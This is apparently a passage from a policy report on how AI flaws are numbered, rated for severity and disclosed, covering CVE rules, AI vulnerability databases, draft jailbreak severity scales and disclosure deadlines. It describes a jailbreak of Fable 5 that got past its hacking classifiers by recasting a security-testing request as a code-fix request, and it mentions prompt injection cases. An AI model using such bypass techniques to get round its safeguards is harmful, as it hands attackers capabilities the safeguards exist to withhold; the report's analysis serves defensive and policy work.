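The test of independent repair can be hard to apply even when everyone agrees that a flaw should get an identifier. Suppose that Larch, the invented assistant that gave children's medicine doses in Welsh, had also answered 28 of 50 questions in Irish and 30 of 50 in Breton before the repair. Although Larch's flaw would not normally qualify for a CVE ID, it shows the difficulty, because the behavior in the three languages could count as one flaw or three.

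By the test, the number of flaws depends on which repair the engineers choose. Suppose they retrain the filter on Welsh examples, and Irish answers fall to 4 of 50 but Breton answers fall only to 27. Welsh and Irish then count as one flaw and Breton as another. If the engineers had instead blocked a list of Welsh phrases, Irish answers would not have fallen, and the total would be three. If they had translated every message into English before filtering it, all three languages might have improved together and counted as one flaw.

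Reworded jailbreaks raise the same counting problem on a larger scale. A developer can block one exact prompt without blocking its variations, so strictly applying a rule that counts each separately fixable flaw would make every rewording a new flaw. A language model can produce thousands of rewordings in an afternoon, so the total would depend on how long someone ran it. Grouping prompts by technique is more useful, but the count would still depend on how broadly people define each technique.

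A developer could often test whether several reports describe the same flaw. It would repair the flaw in one report, rerun the prompts from the others, and merge every report whose prompts' success rate falls below a published threshold, such as the 10% that Larch's developer used. This takes time, and a CNA often has to assign an ID before any repair exists. The CVE Program's rules let CNAs split or merge IDs later, and choose between a new ID and the existing one when a fix proves incomplete. Two careful CNAs could therefore report different totals for the same set of jailbreaks.

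Another problem is deciding whether a flaw that reappears in a model's successor should keep the same ID. In software, one CVE ID can cover several versions of a program if they contain the same vulnerability, and engineers can check by comparing the code. Suppose Larch 4 gives doses in Welsh again. If the developer made Larch 4 by training Larch 3.2 further, the new model started from the old one's parameters, which is a good reason to keep the same ID. If the developer trained Larch 4 from scratch, the two models may have no parameters in common, and the rule on shared code suggests a new ID.

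The pharmacist wouldn't know how the developer made Larch 4. She would see the same wrong answers and reasonably conclude that the flaw had come back. If it were given a new ID with no link to the old one, the database wouldn't show that it had returned. The CVE Program encourages CNAs to explain relationships between IDs where this helps, so the new record could refer to the old one. A record can also identify an affected product by date, which would help with hosted models because a developer may change them without renaming them.

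If two rival assistants, Larch and Alder, both fail in Welsh but share no code, the flaw in each would get its own number. Someone looking for every assistant that fails in Welsh would then also need a label for the type of failure.

### Four databases with four units

Spring and colleagues distinguish between a vulnerability in a product, an instance of it on one computer, and the category it belongs to. Databases of AI failures also record things at different levels. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these databases to see which could help defenders.

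The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open-source project that accepts reports of behavioural flaws as well as security problems. The AI Incident Database collects accounts of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did.

| Database | What one entry records | How an entry gets in | Size | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List | One vulnerability in one or more products | A CNA assigns an ID and cites a public source | About 327,000 records in April 2026 | CNAs add records daily |
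| AVID | A vulnerability, or a report that may support one | Contributors submit it | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports visible in early 2026 | No visible vulnerability entries dated after 2023, but two reports dated 2025 |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique, with separate case studies | MITRE adds it, partly from outside contributions | Dozens of case studies | MITRE maintains it |
| AI Incident Database | One event of alleged harm or near-harm | Anyone can submit a report, which editors review | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports in March 2026 | Basic details are nearly always complete, but classifications often aren't |

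One of AVID's 2025 reports concerns a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. It classified the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in" differently depending on which country followed. The CVE List would probably exclude this problem because no attacker is involved, but AVID gave it an identifier, AVID-2025-R0002. A user had pointed out the flaw on Twitter in March 2022, so the year in the identifier does not indicate when it was first noticed.

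AVID shows that behavioural flaws can be given identifiers in a public list, but its small size suggests that such a list achieves little without regular contributors. Krawczyk and colleagues take the reports from 2025 as a sign that the project is still active, though two visible reports in a year are far too few to track the whole field. Structured reports like those FLARE-AI produces could make submissions easier, but someone would still have to check them and merge duplicates.

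The AI Incident Database has about four reports for each incident, because several news outlets often cover the same event. A chart of reports therefore partly measures press attention. The database has a separate category, called "issues", for harms that haven't happened yet.

The pharmacist's discovery would count differently in each of the four databases, so adding their totals would produce a meaningless number. The CVE List would normally have no entry, because an attacker gains nothing from the wrong doses. AVID could accept one report. ATLAS would probably have nothing to add, since nobody attacked Larch. The AI Incident Database could record an issue. If a child later became ill and 12 newspapers covered the case, it could list one incident with 12 reports.

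### How many CVE records concern AI

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) analysed about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025, using a group of AI agents to sort each record into one of three classes. The agents worked in an actor-critic arrangement, where one proposes an answer and another criticises it. Records that involved an attack on a model's learned behaviour were then sorted further, using a NIST classification of such attacks.

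| Class | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in machine-learning software | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks on AI itself ("adversarial AI") | 0.52% | 670 |
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

Among the AI-related records, conventional software problems outnumber attacks on AI by about two to one. The OpenAI and NVIDIA positions would produce roughly this ratio, since both favour assigning identifiers to faults in ordinary software. Maugeri also found that records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024 and that several of NIST's categories had little coverage. These findings may reflect the rules for assigning identifiers as much as what attackers do.

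The smaller percentages are sensitive to classification errors. If the agents wrongly put just 0.25% of the other 127,300 records in the adversarial class, that would add about 320 false entries, nearly half of the class. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented related research in which language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at naming the exact type of weakness. The results didn't support relying on the models as authoritative classifiers. Maugeri's task was different, but Okeke's findings are a reason to check a sample by hand before relying on the 0.52% figure.

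CVE records are also short. The description of EchoLeak is a single sentence that mentions command injection in Copilot and information disclosure, but not the e-mail or how the data got out. Maugeri recommends that future studies also use the full advisories. Researchers would then be less likely to misclassify a flaw because of a brief description, though they would still miss every flaw that never received a CVE number.

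### Strain on the CVE Program

AI developers would be borrowing from a system that already has trouble with its workload. The CVE List had about 140,000 entries in August 2020, according to Spring and colleagues, and 327,000 by April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, counted 18,247 new records by mid-April, an average of 174 a day, up from 132 in 2025. He expected 70,135 for the whole year, 45.6% more than in 2025. Reaching that total would require about 199 new records a day for the rest of the year.

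Some of this growth comes from wider participation. The number of CNAs rose from about 120 in 2020 to 480 by the time of the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) and more than 530 by August 2026, so more organisations now record vulnerabilities that might once have gone unnumbered. AI tools also find vulnerabilities quickly and generate many of the reports that CNAs must check.

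The CVE Program held a forum on 30 July 2026 to discuss these tools, and more than 700 people registered. The CVE Program (2026) records that many participants had seen a sharp increase in work, and some described ten times as many reports as before. They complained of duplicates, false claims and polished reports about problems that weren't vulnerabilities. Some also said that AI helped them reproduce bugs and write records. People who were struggling may have been more likely to attend, so the responses don't measure the average change across the industry.

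Gamblin told the forum that the CVE Program exists to solve a naming problem and that more names don't necessarily mean more danger. Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security added that finding vulnerabilities faster doesn't immediately produce more records, because people still have to review and coordinate them. A backlog can therefore keep a rise in discoveries from showing up in the count for months.

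People who run the CVE programme disagree about whether it can cope. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) quotes Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, which oversees the programme, as saying it "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a CVE Board member, doubted it could keep up. Cerkovnik's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time.

The NVD's reduced service could affect AI entries in particular. A prompt injection flaw in a small company's assistant may fall outside every group NIST now prioritizes. Its record would then contain only what the CNA supplied, and researchers would find it harder to identify the flaw as an AI vulnerability.

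The CVE Program is also giving AI companies a larger role. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that the program had granted OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for vulnerabilities their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets an initial period of six months, followed by a review.

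Under the pilot, a company must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and check for duplicates. It can't assign an ID if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. Other suppliers can choose which CNA to use, and the AI company may assign the ID if nobody has done so after 72 hours. The company should leave out problems that attackers could reach only in unsupported or unrealistic installations. These conditions should reduce the number of poor records, but the companies could still add a great many valid ones.

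The pilot's terms contain no new rules for jailbreaks or behavioural flaws in the companies' own models. If Claude found 1,000 vulnerabilities in other people's software, the CVE List could grow by 1,000 without recording any flaws in Claude. Anyone counting "AI vulnerabilities" would have to separate flaws in AI systems from flaws that AI found in other software.

### What a count of entries can show

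If the entries in a database are well documented and duplicates have been merged, counting them gives the minimum number of flaws that existed. The count leaves out flaws that people didn't find, chose not to report, or couldn't assign an identifier under the rules. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* worried that AI vulnerabilities attract so much attention that companies may prefer not to look for them. A company that looks carefully and publishes what it finds could easily have the longest list.

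Comparisons between developers are therefore risky even within one database. Microsoft assigned a CVE ID to a leak on its own servers, and OpenAI generally would not, so the number of CVE IDs for Copilot and ChatGPT can't show which is safer. As with bounty reports, it is more reasonable to compare one developer's counts over time, as long as its rules stay the same. An increase in OpenAI's entries, for example, could mean that outsiders were finding more vulnerabilities in the software it distributes, but it would not be evidence about jailbreaks.

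Identifiers are more useful for following individual flaws than for producing totals. If Larch's flaw had a public identifier, the pharmacist could look it up when Larch 4 came out, run the same 50 questions and add her result to the record. Customers could then see whether the fix had lasted, even if nobody knew how many other flaws Larch had.

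## Rating how severe a flaw is

Suppose Larch's developer and Alder's developer each close 100 flaw reports in a year. Larch's developer takes 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 5 days to fix a minor one. Alder's developer is slower at both, taking 50 days and 10. But 60 of the reports about Larch are serious and only 10 of those about Alder are, so Larch's developer averages 20 days and Alder's averages 14, which makes the slower company look faster. Real companies' reports could easily differ this much, because a bounty that pays only for dangerous jailbreaks attracts few reports of anything else.

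Comparing serious flaws only with other serious flaws solves the problem, as long as both companies define "serious" the same way. Software vendors have had a common severity scale, CVSS, for about two decades. The large AI developers began drafting one for jailbreaks in 2026, after a dispute over a single bypass took a leading model offline for almost three weeks.

### What CVSS leaves out

The basic CVSS score rates a vulnerability in isolation. The missing password check in the file-sharing program scores 7.5 whether attackers exploit it daily or have never noticed it, and whether the files are medical records or contain nothing sensitive. CVSS has optional questions about a customer's own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber observes that most organisations don't answer them. The blog also cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at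 random.

Security teams have tried to fill the gap with other measures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can give an organisation the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy for an eighth of the repair work. But EPSS doesn't account for which computers matter most to the organisation either.

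The US government has now stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which applies to federal civilian agencies. The text of CISA's *Bod 26-04* describes its aim as timely action on high-risk vulnerabilities "while deferring action against low-risk vulnerabilities". An agency has to answer four questions about each vulnerability:

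- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the vulnerability in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to use?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- How much control does a successful attack give?

A decision tree method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) turns the answers into a deadline. Executive Gov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that agencies have three days to fix the worst cases, in which attackers are already using an automatable exploit on an exposed system and gain full control. The directive replaces two older ones. Automox, which sells patching software, summarises the older deadlines as 15 days for vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems and roughly two weeks for anything in CISA's catalogue.

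Agencies have 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026. Matching rules become compulsory on the same date under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use (FedRAMP, 2026).

Under the directive, the urgency of the file-sharing vulnerability depends on where an agency has installed the program, and it rises if attacks begin. A developer could assess a jailbreak in a similar way. It knows whether the model is open to the public, and it can test whether a script can repeat the jailbreak. CISA's catalogue lists only vulnerabilities with CVE IDs, so it's little help with jailbreaks, but the developer of a hosted model can search its own logs for earlier uses. The directive similarly requires agencies, in some cases, to check whether an attacker got in before they installed the patch.

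The question about control is harder to adapt. Someone who jailbreaks a chat assistant usually gets help with something harmful rather than control over a computer, and the value of that help depends on what they could do without it. The US government and Anthropic came to very different conclusions about this in June 2026.

### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers that screen conversations for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to prevent the public from using that ability.

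Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the method as rephrasing a security-testing exercise as a request to fix code.

The US government learned of Amazon's report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after their release. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

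Anthropic then gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

The company also trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

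Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much their wording varied. Even if the classifier blocked every attempt, Anthropic would need 299 attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%. Testing only Amazon's original wording would also provide little evidence of how the classifier handles rewordings.

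Attackers can also keep trying until one attempt succeeds, although Anthropic adds that the answers they get may not contain enough detail to help them. Resilient Cyber says CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic reports only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The repair's drawback is that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the user is told and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the repair did little to keep this ability from attackers.

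Anthropic considers the bypass minor, arguing that Amazon's technique only got through low-risk requests that Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. Techzine agreed that the bypass was "minor" at most, but acknowledged knowing very little about the specifics.

The government was worried about national security, specifically, according to Resilient Cyber, about offensive hacking abilities reaching the wrong hands. Fable 5 had Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic also states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes only repeat Amazon's examples, so they are weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced on harder tasks. The government had known about the bypass for a few days at most and could reasonably want to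 know more, though shutting out every foreign user was a drastic way to gain time.

### Two draft scales for jailbreaks

Anthropic responded by proposing a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The early draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

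In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which Anthropic belongs, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards. This version is a draft, and Tom's Hardware reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

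The two drafts ask similar questions. Tom's Hardware calls them strikingly similar, but had no confirmation that Anthropic helped to write the Forum's version.

| Component | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: what the jailbreak adds to existing tools | 0 for nothing; 4 for expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0 for nothing; 3 for roughly what a model could do without safeguards |
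| Breadth: how many kinds of task it works on | 0 for a single vulnerability; more for a technique that works on many targets or attack types | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use: how much effort an attack takes | Low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries; high if it works on the first or second try | 0 if an expert must steer the model; 3 if a novice can start a largely automatic attack |
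| Ease of discovery: how easily an attacker can get the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public or nearly so | 0 if it takes a great deal of money, special access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |

On Anthropic's scale, capability gain concerns hacking expertise, and ease of use concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that takes great skill to perform may still produce something that impresses a professional hacker. Unreliable results lower the capability gain because the attacker still needs the expert whom the jailbreak was supposed to replace. For example, if only one in ten of the vulnerabilities that a model reports is real, an expert has to pick it out.

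A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic's test results would put Amazon's bypass at this level. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four numbers to get a provisional level. The scorer may raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic lists three reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, a fix is unlikely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed flaw.

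Anthropic plans to respond faster to more severe flaws. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It does not specify how many days a response will take at lower severity levels.

The Forum groups its components into severity (capability gain and breadth) and likelihood (ease of use and ease of discovery), then combines them into a final rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware describes capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, high scores on the other components can't make it serious. For example, getting a model to help overwhelm a website with traffic adds little, because criminals already sell that service. The Forum stresses that a capability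 gain score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still deal with it under their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

A third scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), covers a wider range of AI vulnerabilities. OWASP, an application security non-profit, is developing it and had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. Like CVSS, AIVSS produces a numerical score, and it has an interactive calculator. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, reports that AIVSS covers poisoned training data and misaligned agents and has incorporated SSVC's decision trees.

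AIVSS focuses first on agents, where the consequences of a jailbreak depend heavily on what the model can reach. Resilient Cyber gives the example of one jailbreak that works on both a customer service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's servers. The agent could do far more damage, but neither jailbreak scale has a component for this. A reasonable defence is that a developer can't know how every customer uses its model. CVSS left customers to adjust its scores for the same reason, and most of them never did.

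### The same two jailbreaks on both scales

The code-review jailbreak is a hypothetical case in which a prompt that anyone can find online gets a protected model to look for common mistakes in any program a user pastes in. The prompt works on the first try and needs no skill. Free scanning tools and older models find the same mistakes.

The browser jailbreak, also a hypothetical example, gets the model to find an unknown vulnerability in a popular web browser and write a working attack on it, work that would take a leading expert weeks. The technique fails on every other target, and an expert has to guide the model through many failed attempts. A researcher found the jailbreak in a week, using an ordinary account, and told only the developer.

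| Component | Code-review jailbreak, Anthropic | Code-review jailbreak, Forum | Browser jailbreak, Anthropic | Browser jailbreak, Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of use | Not scored | 3 | 0 or close to it | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | Not scored | 3 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Sum | CJS-0 without a sum | 7 or 8 out of 12 | About 4 | 4 or 5 out of 12 |

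The sums on the Forum's scale are misleading on their own because they rank a nearly worthless jailbreak above a dangerous one. The rule on capability gain corrects this by keeping the nearly worthless one, the code-review jailbreak, at the bottom. Anthropic's scale gets the same result by stopping at zero.

The browser jailbreak rates differently on the two scales. On the Forum's scale, a capability gain of 3 should keep the rating up even though the jailbreak is narrow and difficult to use. On Anthropic's, the sum is low for something so dangerous, and someone has to decide to raise the level. Anthropic lists a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to do so, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. But two companies using the same scale could make different decisions, and the same jailbreak would then fall into different classes in their statistics.

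The scores for ease of discovery also differ. Anthropic gives 0 because a trusted reporter is keeping the technique secret. The Forum reserves 0 for techniques that are expensive to find or require special access, and neither applies here. The Forum's approach seems safer in this case because one person found the jailbreak in a week with an ordinary account, so others could too, and the developer may not know when they have. If the researcher published the technique, the score would go from 0 to the maximum on Anthropic's scale but rise by only one or two points on the Forum's.

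The top scores for capability gain aren't equivalent either. Anthropic measures the jailbreak against human experts, whereas the Forum compares the result with a model that has no safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak removes every safeguard from a model that is only slightly better at hacking than existing tools. It could get a 3 from the Forum because the safeguards failed completely, but a low score from Anthropic because an attacker gained little.

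### Ratings that change when the model doesn't

Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time of the rating. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

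Ratings could fall much faster than this. In June 2026, a jailbreak that released Mythos 5's full ability to write exploits would have given attackers something new. Within a few months, Anthropic reported that Zhipu AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes a test in which each model made 410 attempts to attack Google's Chrome browser. Mythos succeeded 56 times and GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test, the success rates were 6% for Mythos and 4% for GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that once deserved the highest score for capability gain might now deserve a low one, even if nobody had fixed the flaw.

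There is a good argument for a moving baseline. Blocking a request achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it inconveniences defenders who make similar requests. A developer with a limited number of engineers should assign them to the jailbreak fixes that would make the most difference.

The baseline also lets each company excuse its own flaws by pointing to other companies' flaws. If ten models can all be jailbroken to help with the same attack, each jailbreak gives an attacker nothing the other nine don't, so all ten are rated zero, even though fixing all ten models would take that help away. A rival's careless release can also immediately lower the severity ratings of a developer's flaws.

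Much depends on whether "existing tools" includes other models that someone has jailbroken. If it does, a technique that works on every leading model could score zero on each of them. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying jailbreaks, takes almost the opposite approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* awards more points when a technique affects more companies and models. Its example affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers with an average fidelity of 80%:

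10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) ≈ 6.95

The formula has no baseline, so the release of a new hacking tool wouldn't change the score. It also doesn't distinguish help that attackers badly need from help they could find with a search engine. 0DIN's score is therefore better for deciding how many developers to warn, while a capability-gain score is better for deciding how quickly each should act.

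A moving baseline can distort fix-time statistics. A developer could leave a CJS-3 jailbreak open for six months until other models caught up, then re-rate it as CJS-0 and drop it from the serious class. The delay would improve the developer's record on serious flaws. To prevent this, the developer should keep the rating from the day it confirmed the flaw, along with the date and the list of tools it used for comparison. It can still lower the priority of the repair later, but fix-time statistics should count the flaw in its original class.

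### Flaws without an attacker

The two jailbreak scales apply only to hacking. Neither covers a jailbreak that obtains instructions for making a pathogen, although the same four questions would still make sense for it. The questions don't fit behavioural flaws.

When Larch gave parents wrong doses in Welsh, no attacker gained a capability, so the flaw would score zero on a scale based on attacker capability. It would also score zero under CVSS, because no data leaked or changed and the service stayed up. But 9 of the pharmacist's 50 Welsh questions produced an excessive dose. At that rate, if 200 parents a month asked similar questions, about 36 of them would be given an excessive dose.

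A useful rating for such a flaw would need to account for how often it occurs, how many people encounter it, how badly it could hurt each of them and whether they are likely to notice it. A plausible but wrong dose is much more dangerous than a nonsensical answer, because a parent who gets nonsense will probably look elsewhere.

Multiplying these numbers together works reasonably well for one kind of harm but poorly across different kinds. If an assistant praises a million weak business plans, someone has to decide how many such cases are as bad as one poisoned child, and no formula can determine that number. Rating harm to individuals and harm to society separately, as some of the academics consulted for FLARE-AI wanted, at least makes that judgement visible.

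Until there is a scale for rating the severity of behavioural flaws, developers should report them in a separate category. Scoring their severity as zero would make them look harmless, and leaving them out would reward developers for ignoring them.

### Who should own the scale

A severity rating can now affect whether a company can sell its product. Anthropic wants a common standard partly because governments have no agreed threshold for acting on a jailbreak. If CJS-4 became that threshold, a developer whose model was close to it would have a strong incentive to give a lower score. Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level offers some protection, but it doesn't cover the initial decision on capability gain. A single zero there ends the process, so a company under pressure could most easily underrate a flaw at that step.

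Techzine describes Anthropic as trying to set the rules for the whole industry. The Forum's draft has wider support, but the companies behind it would also be rating their own models. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale maintained by these companies will lack credibility, and would prefer an organisation with broader membership, such as OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI. It considers AIVSS the most natural project to maintain the scale, but this is the view of one of the project's founders. It worries more that each developer and regulator will adopt a different scale, and that everyone else will have to translate between them.

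Developers have knowledge that an outside body can't easily get. The Forum's highest score for capability gain requires a comparison with a model that has no safeguards, and usually only the developer can run that version. An outside researcher could show that a jailbreak produced a working exploit, but not how much more the model could do.

In software, FIRST maintains CVSS, but vendors and finders do the scoring. Jailbreak ratings could work the same way. Because the baseline changes over time, the organisation that maintains the scale would also have to publish a dated list of the models and tools that count as existing, so that a developer couldn't choose a convenient comparison.

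Finders could then propose their own scores and challenge the developer's, and a government laboratory could check the most serious cases. Anthropic has promised its government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, which would let a centre such as CAISI make the comparison that outside researchers can't. Checking every rating would take too many people, but the laboratory should also check a sample of the flaws rated zero, because nobody has much reason to look again at a jailbreak that its developer has rated harmless.

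## Setting the time between private report and publication

The pharmacist who found Larch's dosing flaw hopes to give a conference talk about it. Larch's developer answered her and repaired the filter, so the talk can no longer put anyone at risk. If the developer had accepted her report and done nothing for months, she would have had to choose between staying silent while parents received wrong doses and announcing the flaw before it was fixed. With a disclosure window, the finder settles that choice at the start by telling the developer when she intends to publish.

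### The argument for a deadline

Supporters of a fixed window rely on four claims:

- The vendor can repair the flaw before the window closes.
- Attackers are unlikely to learn of the flaw in the meantime.
- Once the window closes, publication helps users more than attackers.
- The vendor works faster because it knows the date.

Whether a shorter window helps users depends largely on whether it makes the vendor work faster. Suppose a repair takes 70 days regardless of the deadline. With a 90-day window, users have a patch before the details appear. With a 30-day window, attackers can read about an unpatched vulnerability for 40 days, and users benefit only if they can protect themselves another way, such as by switching off a feature. But if the shorter window makes the vendor finish in 35 days, the public exposure lasts only 5 days, and anyone who had already found the vulnerability in secret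 has 35 fewer days to exploit it.

The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in many companies' products. In 2020, Security Magazine reported that, by the team's count, vendors had fixed 97.7% of the vulnerabilities within the deadline. Ninety days was evidently long enough for most of these vendors. The figure is weaker evidence that the deadline made them work faster, because it doesn't compare these vulnerabilities with similar ones reported without a deadline.

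### The software windows

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors half as long. CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the vulnerability or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

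When the 45-day rule was new, critics also attacked it as too long. The security specialist Alan Paller told Government Technology that waiting for a vendor's fix helped criminals, who didn't need 45 days. He also conceded that CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did.

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. Vendors had 90 days to release a patch, and if they met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the patch's release before publishing technical details, to give users time to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47, which led to publication on day 77. A vendor could ask for 14 extra days. If attackers were already using the vulnerability, the vendor had 7 days instead of 90.

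In July 2025, Google Project Zero began to announce each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement gives the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details. One entry on Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a report to Apple about macOS on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Project Zero made the change because, as Willis (2025) explains, a patch often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may repair its driver, for example, but phone owners remain exposed until the phone makers include the repair in their own updates. With the early announcement, phone makers and other companies further down the chain can ask the supplier about a repair they might not otherwise have heard of.

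### Why the windows shrank in 2026

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and the grace period. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), it now publishes 90 days after a report, whether or not the bug has been patched. The window will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team also used a flat 90 days by default in 2020, but it made this change because of AI.

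Language models make it more likely that someone else will find the same vulnerability before publication. They also help attackers work out what a patch fixes, so withholding the details for a month after the patch protects users less than it used to. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it has too little time to negotiate over each one.

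The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes cases that support these reasons. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online store for free, and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in half an hour. In another case, a researcher agreed to a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions. Other people independently found and published the same kind of vulnerability within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready.

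A few striking cases can't establish how often others find the same vulnerability, partly because a flaw that makes a shop give away its goods is easier to notice than an obscure memory error. But the rate matters a great deal. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else finds a vulnerability, the chance over 90 days is 27% (1 − 0.9³). If the monthly chance is 50%, the chance over 90 days is about 88%, and even a 30-day window would leave a 50% chance.

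Anthropic, which uses Claude to find vulnerabilities in other people's software, announced shorter windows three days after Project Zero. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that maintainers will have 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule when a repair is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timeline for the vulnerabilities OpenAI finds. It usually requires the vendor's consent to publish, but allows publication without it if the vendor is unresponsive or hasn't acted with enough diligence.

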